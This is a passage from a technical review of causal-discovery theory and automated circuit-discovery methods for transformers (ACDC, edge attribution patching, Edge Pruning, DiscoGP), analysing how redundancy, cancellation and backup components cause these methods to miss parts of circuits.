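A researcher can also make a variable a most immediate child by intervening on the network. Mazaheri and colleagues use hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes, as knocking out a gene or ablating a component does. A hard intervention on $X_2$ blocks the path through it and leaves the arrow $X_1 \to X_3$ as the only route, so $X_3$ becomes a most immediate child of $X_1$ under that intervention.

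Intervention-immediacy faithfulness is the assumption that, when a researcher fixes any set of variables by intervention, also changing A changes the distribution of every variable that is a most immediate child of A under those interventions. It does not cover variables that A still reaches by several paths. The method also relies on the assumption that an intervention affects only the variables downstream of it, which follows from how causal models work.

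Mazaheri and colleagues show how much weaker this assumption is for linear systems with noise of variance 1. They define a version with a threshold $\lambda$, which requires the mean of each most immediate child to shift by at least $\lambda$ per unit of change in its cause. A system satisfies this version exactly when every arrow has a strength of at least $\lambda$, regardless of the sums and products of strengths along competing routes. The three-variable example satisfies it for any $\lambda$ up to 0.4, although it violates strong faithfulness at every threshold.

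If strengths range uniformly from −1 to 1, a graph with $m$ arrows violates the condition with probability $1-(1-\lambda)^m$. The ten-variable graph of parallel routes has 16 arrows, so the probability is 1.6% at $\lambda = 0.001$ and 15% at $\lambda = 0.01$. For strong faithfulness, the lower bounds at the same values of $\lambda$ were 64% and over 99.9%. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the probability is still 81%, but every violation comes from a weak arrow, which researchers may be content to miss.

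### Recovering the graph

The first of two algorithms by Mazaheri and colleagues allows interventions on any number of variables at once:

1. Change each variable alone and draw an arrow from it to every other variable whose distribution changes.
2. Wherever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, add a direct arrow between them as well.
3. Go through the variables in causal order. For each arrow V → W, hold all other remaining candidate causes of W fixed and change V. Delete the arrow if W does not change.

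In the three-variable example, step 1 finds $X_1 \to X_2$ and $X_2 \to X_3$ but misses $X_1 \to X_3$ because of the cancellation. Step 2 adds the missing arrow, since a chain leads from $X_1$ to $X_3$. Step 3 then holds $X_2$ fixed and changes $X_1$. Each unit increase in $X_1$ lowers $X_3$ by 0.4, so the algorithm keeps the arrow and the graph is correct. If $X_1$ had no direct effect on $X_3$, $X_3$ would not have changed, and the algorithm would have deleted the arrow.

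The same thing happens in general. Cancellation requires at least two paths, so a hidden arrow always has a chain alongside it, which step 2 can use to restore the arrow. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the true graph of $n$ variables with a number of interventions that grows as $n^2$, some on as many as $n-1$ variables at once. For ten variables that means at most 55 experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012), which dates from 2005, gives a worst case of four experiments for ten variables, but it assumes ordinary faithfulness, which rules out cancellation.

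Biologists can rarely knock out nine genes together, so the second algorithm works with at most $k$ simultaneous interventions. Before it tests an arrow from V to W, it finds the smallest set of variables that blocks every other path between them. If the set has fewer than $k$ members, the algorithm holds them fixed, changes V and checks W as before. Otherwise, it keeps the arrow without testing it.

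Whether $k$ is large enough depends on the pairs of variables that have no direct arrow between them. For each such pair, take the smallest number of variables that blocks every directed path from one to the other, and let $\kappa_{\max}$ be the largest of these numbers. The algorithm recovers the true graph if

$$k > \kappa_{\max}$$

By a standard theorem in graph theory, the size of the smallest blocking set equals the maximum number of parallel paths, meaning paths that share no intermediate variable. If a source acts on a target through eight separate intermediates, a researcher must hold all eight fixed while changing the source, which takes nine simultaneous interventions, to rule out a direct effect.

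With a smaller $k$, the algorithm returns what Mazaheri and colleagues call the $k$-robust transitive closure, which is the true graph plus a false arrow between any two variables that fewer than $k$ held variables cannot separate. With $k = 1$, this graph has an arrow between every pair joined by a chain, so the algorithm gives the same answer for A → B → C whether or not A also acts on C directly. Under the assumption, however, it never deletes a true arrow. PC and most circuit searches can delete true arrows because they discard whatever shows no effect, which is a worse error than adding false ones for anyone worried about overlooking mechanisms.

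### The simulations

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the second algorithm on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each, using 1,000 samples per intervention. They compared it with PC, using interventions to orient PC's arrows, and with IGSP, which combines observational and interventional data but still relies on independence tests. They scored each method by how many arrows had to be added, deleted or reversed to correct its graph.

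With strengths between −1 and 1, the result depended on how far each intervention shifted its variable. Shifts of one standard deviation of the noise were too small to detect reliably, and all methods did about equally well. At five standard deviations, the new algorithm beat both other methods once it could intervene on two variables at a time. At ten, with no limit on simultaneous interventions, it made about four errors per graph. The comparison was not quite even because the new algorithm could request further experiments as it ran, while the others worked from a fixed set.

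A second simulation hardly tests cancellation, though it is meant to show the new algorithm's advantage there. Arrow strengths were between −0.1 and 0.1, so a path of two arrows has a strength of at most 0.01 in magnitude, while a direct arrow averages 0.05. Indirect paths can therefore seldom offset a direct one. The other algorithms made 15 to 19 errors at every intervention size, and the new algorithm made about six at five standard deviations. This mostly shows that strong interventions reveal weak arrows that 1,000 passive observations miss, so the support for robustness to cancellation comes from the proofs.

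### From variables to transformer components

Mazaheri and colleagues write about systems such as gene networks. They have not proved that their theorems apply to transformers, so applying them here is an inference. The middle column of the table gives the nearest counterpart of each assumption in a neural network.

| Assumption | Counterpart in a network | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal faithfulness | A component that matters varies with the output across prompts | Cancelling pathways, duplicate components |
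| Intervention faithfulness | Ablating a component that matters changes the output | Cancelling pathways, duplicate components |
| Intervention-immediacy faithfulness | Changing a component changes whatever it can reach by only one remaining path | Duplicate components |

Some of the difficulties disappear. Researchers can read a complete list of candidate edges from the wiring, so they can skip the first two steps of the algorithm. The limit on simultaneous interventions hardly matters, because overwriting 150 components takes one run of the network, just as overwriting one does. To test an edge, a researcher can hold every other input to the receiving component fixed and change only what arrives along that edge. This exposes a direct effect even if other pathways normally cancel it.

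Path patching already comes close to this. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes a method that works for any path. Each component that reads from a shared component gets its own copy of it, and only the copies on the path under test receive the corrupted input. This measures a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the part of an effect that travels along chosen routes. The version that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI task holds less fixed, because it freezes all the other attention heads but recomputes the MLP layers and the normalisation. A head's "direct" effect would therefore still look small if a later MLP layer erased what the head had written.

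Pearl's discussion of the contraceptive pill suggests that a direct effect can matter to the behaviour even if it cancels on the test prompts. The pill's total effect on thrombosis depends on how likely a woman is to become pregnant without it, and so on her marital status, among other things. Its direct effect on the blood is the same for everyone, which makes it the better guide to a new population. A head whose effect cancels on one set of prompts could influence the output on another, where the offsetting pathway is inactive.

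However, finding direct effects isn't enough to identify a circuit. The test shows whether one component influences the next, and in a trained network nearly every edge has at least a slight influence. Whether that influence affects the answer depends on the rest of the route. If the nodes are heads and MLP layers, a route through GPT-2 small can pass through any one of twelve heads or none in each layer, and then through the MLP or around it. Researchers can test every edge, but they can't test all $26^{12}$ (about 95 quadrillion) of the resulting routes from input to output.

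Redundancy is a more basic problem, because it breaks even the weaker assumption. Suppose component C is active if A or B is active. With 1 for active and 0 for inactive, $C = A + B - AB$, so switching A on changes C by

$$C(A{=}1) - C(A{=}0) = 1 - B$$

If B is active, A has no effect on C. But the arrow from A to C is the only path between them, so intervention-immediacy faithfulness requires C to change when A does. The algorithm would fail at step 1, because changing A and B separately would produce no response in C. Step 2 could not restore the arrows, because no chain runs alongside them.

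Holding B at 0 instead reveals A's effect, but holding inputs at 0 everywhere hides A's effect when C needs both inputs. In that case $C = AB$, so the effect of A is $B$, which is zero exactly when B is. In a linear system the choice of value for B would not matter, because A's effect would be the same for every value. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works for that patient only together with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if doctors hold aspirin at the untreated level, which is none, but it has one if they prescribe aspirin.

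*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that noising and denoising each miss dependencies that the other detects, extending Heimersheim and Nanda's two-input result to any number of inputs. The paper proposes running both tests. That is enough for either-or arrangements, arrangements that need every input and plain sums, but not for every arrangement. If C is active when at least two of three inputs are, noising one input leaves two active and C stays on, while denoising one input leaves two inactive and C stays off. Neither test detects any of the inputs, even though each one matters. Detecting an input requires a mixed setting, with one of the other two inputs on and the other off. The number of mixed settings doubles with each further input.

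Averaging can also hide an effect. Eberhardt constructs a system in which $x$ directly affects $z$, but whether it raises or lowers the probability of $z$ depends on two unrecorded variables. The changes across their four equally likely combinations are +0.1, −0.1, +0.025 and −0.025. These average to zero, so no experiment on the recorded variables reveals the arrow, even when only a single path remains. A network has no unrecorded variables, but researchers usually average patching effects over many prompts, so an edge that helps on half of them and hurts about as much on the rest scores about zero. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the averaging explicit by defining each patching score relative to a stated population of intervention tests. Checking the effect on each prompt before averaging would reveal this kind of edge without extra patching runs.

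### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Interpretability papers rarely spell out any of these conditions, according to Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before the evidence can establish a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

- **Circuit completeness:** the components under test account for all the causal pathways.
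- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the output measure captures the behaviour in question.

Redundancy can violate the first two. A duplicate that the search missed violates circuit completeness, and a backup component that becomes active after an ablation violates pathway exclusivity. Lin and Liu point out that a clear patching effect is not evidence against either violation, because the effect can travel through a dormant or parallel pathway.

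One audit covered ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting a network's activity into separate features), causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six partly discussed their assumptions and four stated none. None tested whether its assumptions were false, though three examined how sensitive the results were. Five used a score such as circuit faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so in part. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

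Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the field. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can hardly show whether a paper has such a section, so the larger audit adds almost no evidence on that point. The coders also agreed poorly about disclosure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

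One of Lin and Liu's main examples is unfair. Wang and colleagues' study of the IOI circuit reported backup heads and used a completeness criterion, both of which concern the possibility of parallel pathways, yet Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with it. Wang and colleagues did not, however, state in advance which conditions their causal claims depended on. Lin and Liu want authors to do this by saying whether a claim is causal, naming the strategy that supports it, listing its assumptions, stress-testing at least one of them and explaining what would change if it failed.

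Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that researchers should specify the equivalence class of a result, meaning all the explanations that the experiments cannot tell apart. The $k$-robust transitive closure does this for causal graphs by describing exactly what interventions on $k$ variables leave undetermined. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a change in behaviour after an ablation supports a claim about that particular ablation on the prompts tested, but does not by itself show that the mechanism is located only in the ablated circuit. If a search noises one component at a time, the equivalence class includes networks with further copies of the mechanism, any one of which could produce the behaviour.

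## How automated methods choose edges, tested on four small circuits

Automated methods differ in how much of the network remains when they score an edge. Edge attribution patching scores each edge separately with the rest of the network intact. ACDC removes edges in sequence and scores each one in the network that remains. Mask-learning methods choose all the edges jointly. These differences determine which redundant parts a method can miss, and circuits with two or three components are enough to show how.

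### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to take over the long series of patching experiments that researchers had run by hand. It tries to delete every edge in the graph, working back from the output:

```
H = G                                   (G is the full graph)
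for each component v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge w → v in H:
        H' = H without w → v
        if KL(G, H') − KL(G, H) < τ:
            H = H'                      (delete the edge for good)
return H
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Here it compares the full model's next-token probabilities with those of the remaining graph, averaged over the prompts. ACDC deletes an edge by noising, which means giving the receiving component the sender's value from the corrupted prompt. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ leaves a smaller circuit.

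An edge's score depends on which edges ACDC has already deleted, so the order of the tests can change the result. By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through the heads of each layer in the opposite order.

On IOI sentences from a single template, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The negative name movers were missing. With a much lower threshold, ACDC included them, but the circuit then had 443 edges and several heads with no documented role in the task.

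ACDC runs the network once for every edge it tests, or about 32,000 times for GPT-2 small. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model for programming, has 3.87 million edges.

### Edge attribution patching and EAP-IG

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

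$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(x)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to the receiver's input, taken on the clean prompt. The loss is the negative of the output measure, so a positive score predicts that noising the edge will lower the measure. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

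Syed and colleagues write that the compute ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. That is an overestimate, because ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. EAP still needs far less compute than ACDC.

In a small four-layer model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to overstate them. EAP still matched published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but researchers had found those circuits by hand and may have missed parts of them.

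A gradient describes only what happens near the clean run. If the output is flat there, EAP gives an edge a score of zero even when completely replacing the edge's value would change the output. KL divergence also can't be used as the loss, because on the clean run the model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero.

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by averaging gradients along a path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to the output. If $e$ and $e'$ are the vectors that represent the clean and corrupted prompts at the input, the score is

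$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$ steps, which makes the method up to five times slower than EAP. They build the circuit with a greedy search rather than taking the highest-scoring edges, then delete any edge that is not connected to both the input and the output. On many of their six tasks, the resulting circuits were more faithful than EAP's. Circuits from exact patching scores were sometimes better still, but they warn that even exact patching may give worse circuits than ACDC because it scores each edge independently.

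### Learning a mask over all edges

A mask assigns each edge a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), the input to component $v$ is a blend of clean and corrupted values:

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_u \big( m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, z'_u \big)$$

The network's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the masks, to solve

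$$\min_m \; \mathrm{KL}(G, H_m) \quad \text{subject to removing at least a share } c \text{ of the edges}$$

A penalty enforces the limit on edges. During training, the method draws each mask at random from a distribution that often produces exactly 0 or 1, which keeps the masks from settling in between. It then applies a cutoff, such as 0.5, to decide which edges to keep. Because the objective depends on all the masks at once, the method keeps an edge only if it is useful in combination with the other edges kept.

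DiscoGP, the method of Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, learns masks over individual weights as well as edges, and replaces whatever it removes with zeros. Its objective has three terms. One rewards circuits that give the full model's answer and another rewards small circuits. The third, a completeness loss, concerns what is left of the model when the circuit is gone:

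$$L_{\text{rest}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{x} \Big( \log p_{\text{rest}}(y_1 \mid x) + \dots + \log p_{\text{rest}}(y_K \mid x) \Big)$$

Here $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the output of that remainder, $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the possible answers, and the sum runs over the prompts $x$. The loss is lowest when the remainder gives every answer the same probability. If the remainder can still do the task, the loss is high, and training moves more of the model into the circuit.

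Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on IOI sentences from 30 templates, using one graphics processor and keeping about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges with each method:

| Method | How it scores edges | Time, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence from the model, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | In sequence | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | 0.92 |
| EAP | Separately | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 |
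| Edge Pruning | Jointly | 46 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 |

Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of 0.69. EAP's poor result here is consistent with its good result in Syed and colleagues, who measured overlap with published circuits rather than faithfulness. Edge Pruning takes about the same time however many prompts it uses, because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. It needs more memory than the other methods, and it took 32 processors for CodeLlama-13B. One of the circuits it found in that model had 1,464 of the 3.87 million edges and solved 87.25% of a set of logic problems, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

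### Methods in use in 2026

ACDC is still the textbook method for automated discovery, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 overview, uses it to explain the topic. Researchers also continue to build on it. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues adapted its sequential deletion to image models and reported circuits up to ten times smaller than those of earlier methods. They merged the inputs of all the heads in a layer into one node, which leaves far fewer edges to test.

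EAP and EAP-IG are the usual baselines. Żukowska and colleagues compare their method with both, and so does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which tests a different way of computing the gradient terms. These comparisons often use *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who found that attribution and mask-learning methods located circuits best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

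Two methods from the original ACDC study are now mainly of historical interest. Head importance scoring was a forerunner of EAP, and subnetwork probing was a forerunner of Edge Pruning.

Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a method's circuits at ten sizes. A circuit that contains only one of two duplicates can be perfectly faithful, so the benchmark does not show which method handles redundancy best.

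### Four circuits to work through by hand

In the circuits below, $y$ is the output. $A$, $B$ and the source $S$ are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

- **OR pair:** $y = 1 - (1-A)(1-B)$, so either input is enough.
- **AND pair:** $y = AB$, so both inputs are necessary.
- **Cancelling routes:** $S$ feeds two components, $R_1 = S$ and $R_2 = -S$, and $y = R_1 + R_2$. Here $y$ is only what these routes add to the output, and the rest of the network supplies the answer.
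- **Dormant backup:** the primary component is $P = S$, the backup is $D = S(1-P)$, and $y = P + D$. The backup becomes active only if the signal is present and the primary is silent.

The noising column gives the fall in $y$ when a component is noised, and the denoising column gives the rise when it is denoised. EAP and EAP-IG scores are for whole components, and the EAP-IG integral is exact. The last three columns show which parts remain in the smallest circuit that satisfies each method's objective, with a low threshold for ACDC.

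| Circuit | Part | Noising | Denoising | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR pair | $A$, $B$ (each) | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | Keeps the one tested last | Keeps either one | Keeps both |
| AND pair | $A$, $B$ (each) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | Keeps both | Keeps both | Keeps both |
| Cancelling routes | Source $S$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps | Drops | Drops |
| | Route $R_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Keeps | Drops | Drops |
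| | Route $R_2$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Keeps | Drops | Drops |
| Dormant backup | Primary $P$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | Keeps | Keeps $P$ or $D$ | Keeps |
| | Backup $D$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drops | Keeps $P$ or $D$ | Keeps |

### The OR pair and the AND pair

In the first two rows, noising detects the AND inputs but not the OR inputs, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda described this asymmetry.

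EAP gives the same answers as noising here. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $A$ is $1-B$ in the OR pair, which is zero on the clean run, and $B$ in the AND pair, which is one. EAP-IG averages these gradients while both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. If $\alpha$ is the position along the path, the scores are

$$\text{OR: } \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac12 \qquad\qquad \text{AND: } \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

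EAP-IG therefore detects both inputs in both circuits but cannot tell the two circuits apart. With the usual five steps, the scores are 0.4 for OR and 0.6 for AND. Chen and colleagues conclude that "linear estimation" finds no OR inputs, but they tested only plain EAP.

EAP-IG's scores for duplicates shrink as their number grows. If any one of $n$ components is enough, each gets

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{n-1} d\alpha = \frac{1}{n}$$

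Ten duplicates score 0.1 each, so a search that keeps only the highest-scoring edges may discard them all, although together they produce the whole output. The even split depends on the inputs rising together. If $B$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and $A$ during the second, $B$ gets ¾ and $A$ gets ¼.

ACDC keeps one input of the OR pair. If it tests $A$ first, removing $A$ does not change $y$, so it deletes $A$. With $A$ gone, removing $B$ lowers $y$ to 0, so it keeps $B$. If it tests $B$ first, it keeps $A$ instead. Sequential scoring does better here than separate noising, which would discard both inputs and lose the behaviour, but the resulting circuit does not show that there was a second input.

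Conmy and colleagues reported this limitation in an appendix. They built a one-layer transformer in which two heads each output 1 and the MLP layer computes their OR. ACDC recovered one head. Head importance scoring recovered neither, and subnetwork probing recovered one along with several unnecessary parts. Conmy and colleagues thought many easy fixes existed, but considered it more important to explain real language models first.

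Edge Pruning also keeps one input, for a different reason. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the output is $1-(1-m_A)(1-m_B)$. Two masks of ½ give 0.75, whereas masks of 1 and 0, which have the same total, give 1. The limit on edges therefore favours uneven masks, and the starting values or random draws determine which input survives. Bhaskar and colleagues found that circuits from different starting values were consistently faithful and similar in size. This finding is compatible with an arbitrary choice, since either input makes the circuit equally faithful.

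DiscoGP's completeness loss changes the result by penalizing a circuit that contains only $A$. The rest of the model still has $B$ and gives the right answer, so the loss stays high until the circuit includes $B$ too. Chen and colleagues list DiscoGP among the mask methods that cannot achieve completeness, but their argument applies only to masks trained on faithfulness and size, without a completeness loss.

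The completeness loss can still fail in a deeper network. Suppose $A$ and $B$ both depend on an earlier component, and the circuit contains that component and $A$ but not $B$. Removing the circuit then also disables $B$, so the loss is low even though the circuit omits $B$.

### The cancelling routes

A method can find the cancelling routes by patching either one alone, which moves $y$ by 1. Patching the whole source $S$ misses them. Noising $S$ lowers $R_1$ by 1 and raises $R_2$ by 1, so $y$ stays at 0, and denoising $S$ has no effect either. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $S$ is $1 - 1 = 0$ everywhere on the path, so EAP-IG's averaging does not help.

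ACDC patches one edge at a time, so it keeps both routes and the edges that lead to them, provided that the measure counts any change as damage, as KL divergence does. If a higher $y$ always scores better, deleting $R_2$ improves the score and ACDC removes it. Similarly, when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on GPT-2 small, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. EAP-IG involves the same choice, and Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score because a signed ranking would discard components that work against the right answer.

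The mask methods remove both routes. Deleting them together leaves $y$ at 0, so the circuit has fewer edges and is just as faithful on these prompts. ACDC cannot reach that solution because deleting either route first would make the circuit less faithful. Joint optimisation is usually an advantage, but here it removes two strong effects that might stop cancelling on other prompts.

Effects can also cancel within a single edge. An edge carries a separate signal at each token position, and automated methods commonly add up its scores across positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this cancellation for EAP on the IOI task by ranking GPT-2 small's edges twice, once by adding absolute scores across positions and once by adding signed scores, which can cancel. The two rankings disagreed about 17.1% of the top 1% of edges.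 Rankings made the same way from different sets of prompts disagreed about only 3.9%, so chance differences between prompts explain little of the disagreement. Haklay and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each position separately. AtP*, a corrected form of attribution patching, deals with other cancellations in the gradient estimate.

### The dormant backup

The backup outputs 0 on the clean prompt because the primary is active, and 0 on the corrupted prompt because there is no signal. Noising and denoising therefore each replace a 0 with a 0. EAP and EAP-IG multiply their gradients by the difference between the two outputs, which is also 0, so their scores are 0 regardless of the gradient or the number of steps.

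The backup's effect appears only when the primary is removed. With $P$ set to 0 in the clean run, $D$ becomes 1 and $y$ stays at 1. Noising $D$ then lowers $y$ to 0. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation uses this kind of test.

The backup $D$ also hides the effect of the primary $P$, because noising the whole of $P$ activates $D$ and the measured effect is zero. Patching only the edge from $P$ to the output avoids this, because $D$ still receives $P$'s normal value and stays inactive. That edge gets the full score of 1, and ACDC keeps it. ACDC deletes the edge from $D$ to the output, whichever of the two edges it tests first.

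One score does reveal the backup. Noising only the edge from $P$ to $D$ activates $D$ while $P$ is still working, so $y$ rises from 1 to 2. EAP gives this edge a score of −1, which may put it near the top of the ranking. But the edge from $D$ to the output scores 0 and stays out of the circuit. The edge from $P$ to $D$ then has no path to the output, so Hanna and colleagues' clean-up step would delete it. A researcher who looked at the scores before that step could still notice the edge.

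Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR gates. If the question is which components can be removed, the comparison is exact. With masks $m_P$ and $m_D$, the output is

$$m_P + m_D(1 - m_P) = 1 - (1-m_P)(1-m_D)$$

This is the formula for the OR pair, so Edge Pruning may keep either component, and DiscoGP's completeness loss makes it keep both. Denoising, however, treats the two cases differently. It finds both inputs of an OR pair but misses a dormant backup, because it patches in the backup's value from the clean prompt, which is 0.

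### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues propose adding the noising and denoising effects of each edge. ACDC then compares the sum with its threshold, EAP adds gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, and Edge Pruning averages two separately trained masks. This roughly doubles the computation. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same combination.

For the OR and AND pairs, every input now gets a score of 1. Chen and colleagues also tested the combination on GPT-2 small, using three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, as the OR pair would lead us to expect, since EAP finds neither of that pair's inputs with noising.

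The combination also made the results more stable. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times and counted how many edges differed between the resulting circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, with Edge Pruning, noising alone produced about 90 more differences than the combined approach. It produced 22 more with ACDC and 5 more with EAP. This is also consistent with what happens with the OR pair, where ACDC and Edge Pruning choose arbitrarily between the inputs and EAP makes no such choice.

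Combining the two tests does not help where both give zero, as they do for the cancelling source and the dormant backup. Patching individual edges reveals the cancelling source's two routes and requires no extra computation in an edge-based search. Finding the backup requires removing something else first, and a researcher who doesn't know what to remove has many combinations to try. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but about 528 million pairs of edges.

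## Parallel components and effects that appear only jointly

The OR pair is an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the logic of ablation to David Lewis's counterfactual theory, in which an event E depends on an event C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. Ablation tests the second condition by removing a component and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

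Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, both stones hit it at the same moment, and it breaks. Either stone would have broken the bottle without the other. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither stone caused the bottle to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are active at once and each alone would have been enough.

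In preemption, Suzy's stone breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not. Backup heads are the nearest counterpart to preemption in a network. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others start to matter. This works only if the first ablation reveals the primary component, which it won't if the backup compensates completely. In the dormant-backup example among the four small circuits, noising the primary component had no effect.

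Overdetermination also has a graded form, which is more realistic for a network. Two neurons may each push a third close to its maximum, so that activating both raises it barely more than activating one. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this could happen in any transformer at the softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Once one weight is close to 1, a further contribution to its score hardly changes it. Every attention head contains a softmax, and so does the model's final output.

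The two neurons can have different functions. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, and both make the model more likely to name a country. If every test prompt contains both kinds of term, each neuron looks dispensable. A prompt that mentions rivers and mountains but no political terms would show that the geographical neuron matters. Some redundancy therefore comes from the choice of prompts, and more varied prompts remove it.

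### Dependence along a chain

Mueller's second problem is that dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. The boulder both endangers the hiker and causes the ducking that prevents the death, and these two effects on survival cancel.

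Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. The conditions are that A can bring about every value of B and that every path from A to C passes through B. Both are unlikely to hold in a neural network, where many neurons jointly determine B and many paths avoid it. The whole residual stream at one layer would satisfy the second condition, but it is too coarse to explain much.

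A search that keeps only components that affect the output can therefore lose the parts that explain how other parts work. An earlier study had found a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The circuit included a layer 3 feature for "the next number in the sequence", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, targeting that feature's activation instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the first layer, for lists of numbers in the second, and for increasing sequences in the third. It also contained a feature that responds to numbered citations, which probably reflects the test data more than the mechanism. Keeping every local link would make the graph too large to read, so Mueller recommends keeping some and using varied prompts to filter out the incidental ones.

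### Two objections and a missing example

Mueller argues that the components missed by a search would not be random, in reply to the objection that a search over so many components can miss a few without much harm. If networks encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, circuits will systematically leave out those kinds. Mueller raises this as a possibility and gives no evidence of such differences.

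Another objection is that the bottle either breaks or doesn't, whereas effects in a network come in degrees, so a component that shares a job should still have some effect of its own. Mueller answers that this effect may be very small, and that researchers reintroduce a yes-or-no distinction when they keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold.

Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. He adds that when several components cause the same effect, their contributions are usually additive, so each has a measurable share. How much redundancy harms circuit discovery therefore depends on how far effects in real networks are from additive.

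### The interaction term in activation patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this by comparing noising with denoising. For a given attention head, they call everything that reaches the residual stream without passing through that head the bypass. It consists of what the stream already held and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. The head and the bypass can each have their clean or their corrupted values, which gives four runs of the network. Let $h$ and $r$ be the clean values of the head and the bypass, $h'$ and $r'$ the corrupted ones, and $Y$ the output measure:

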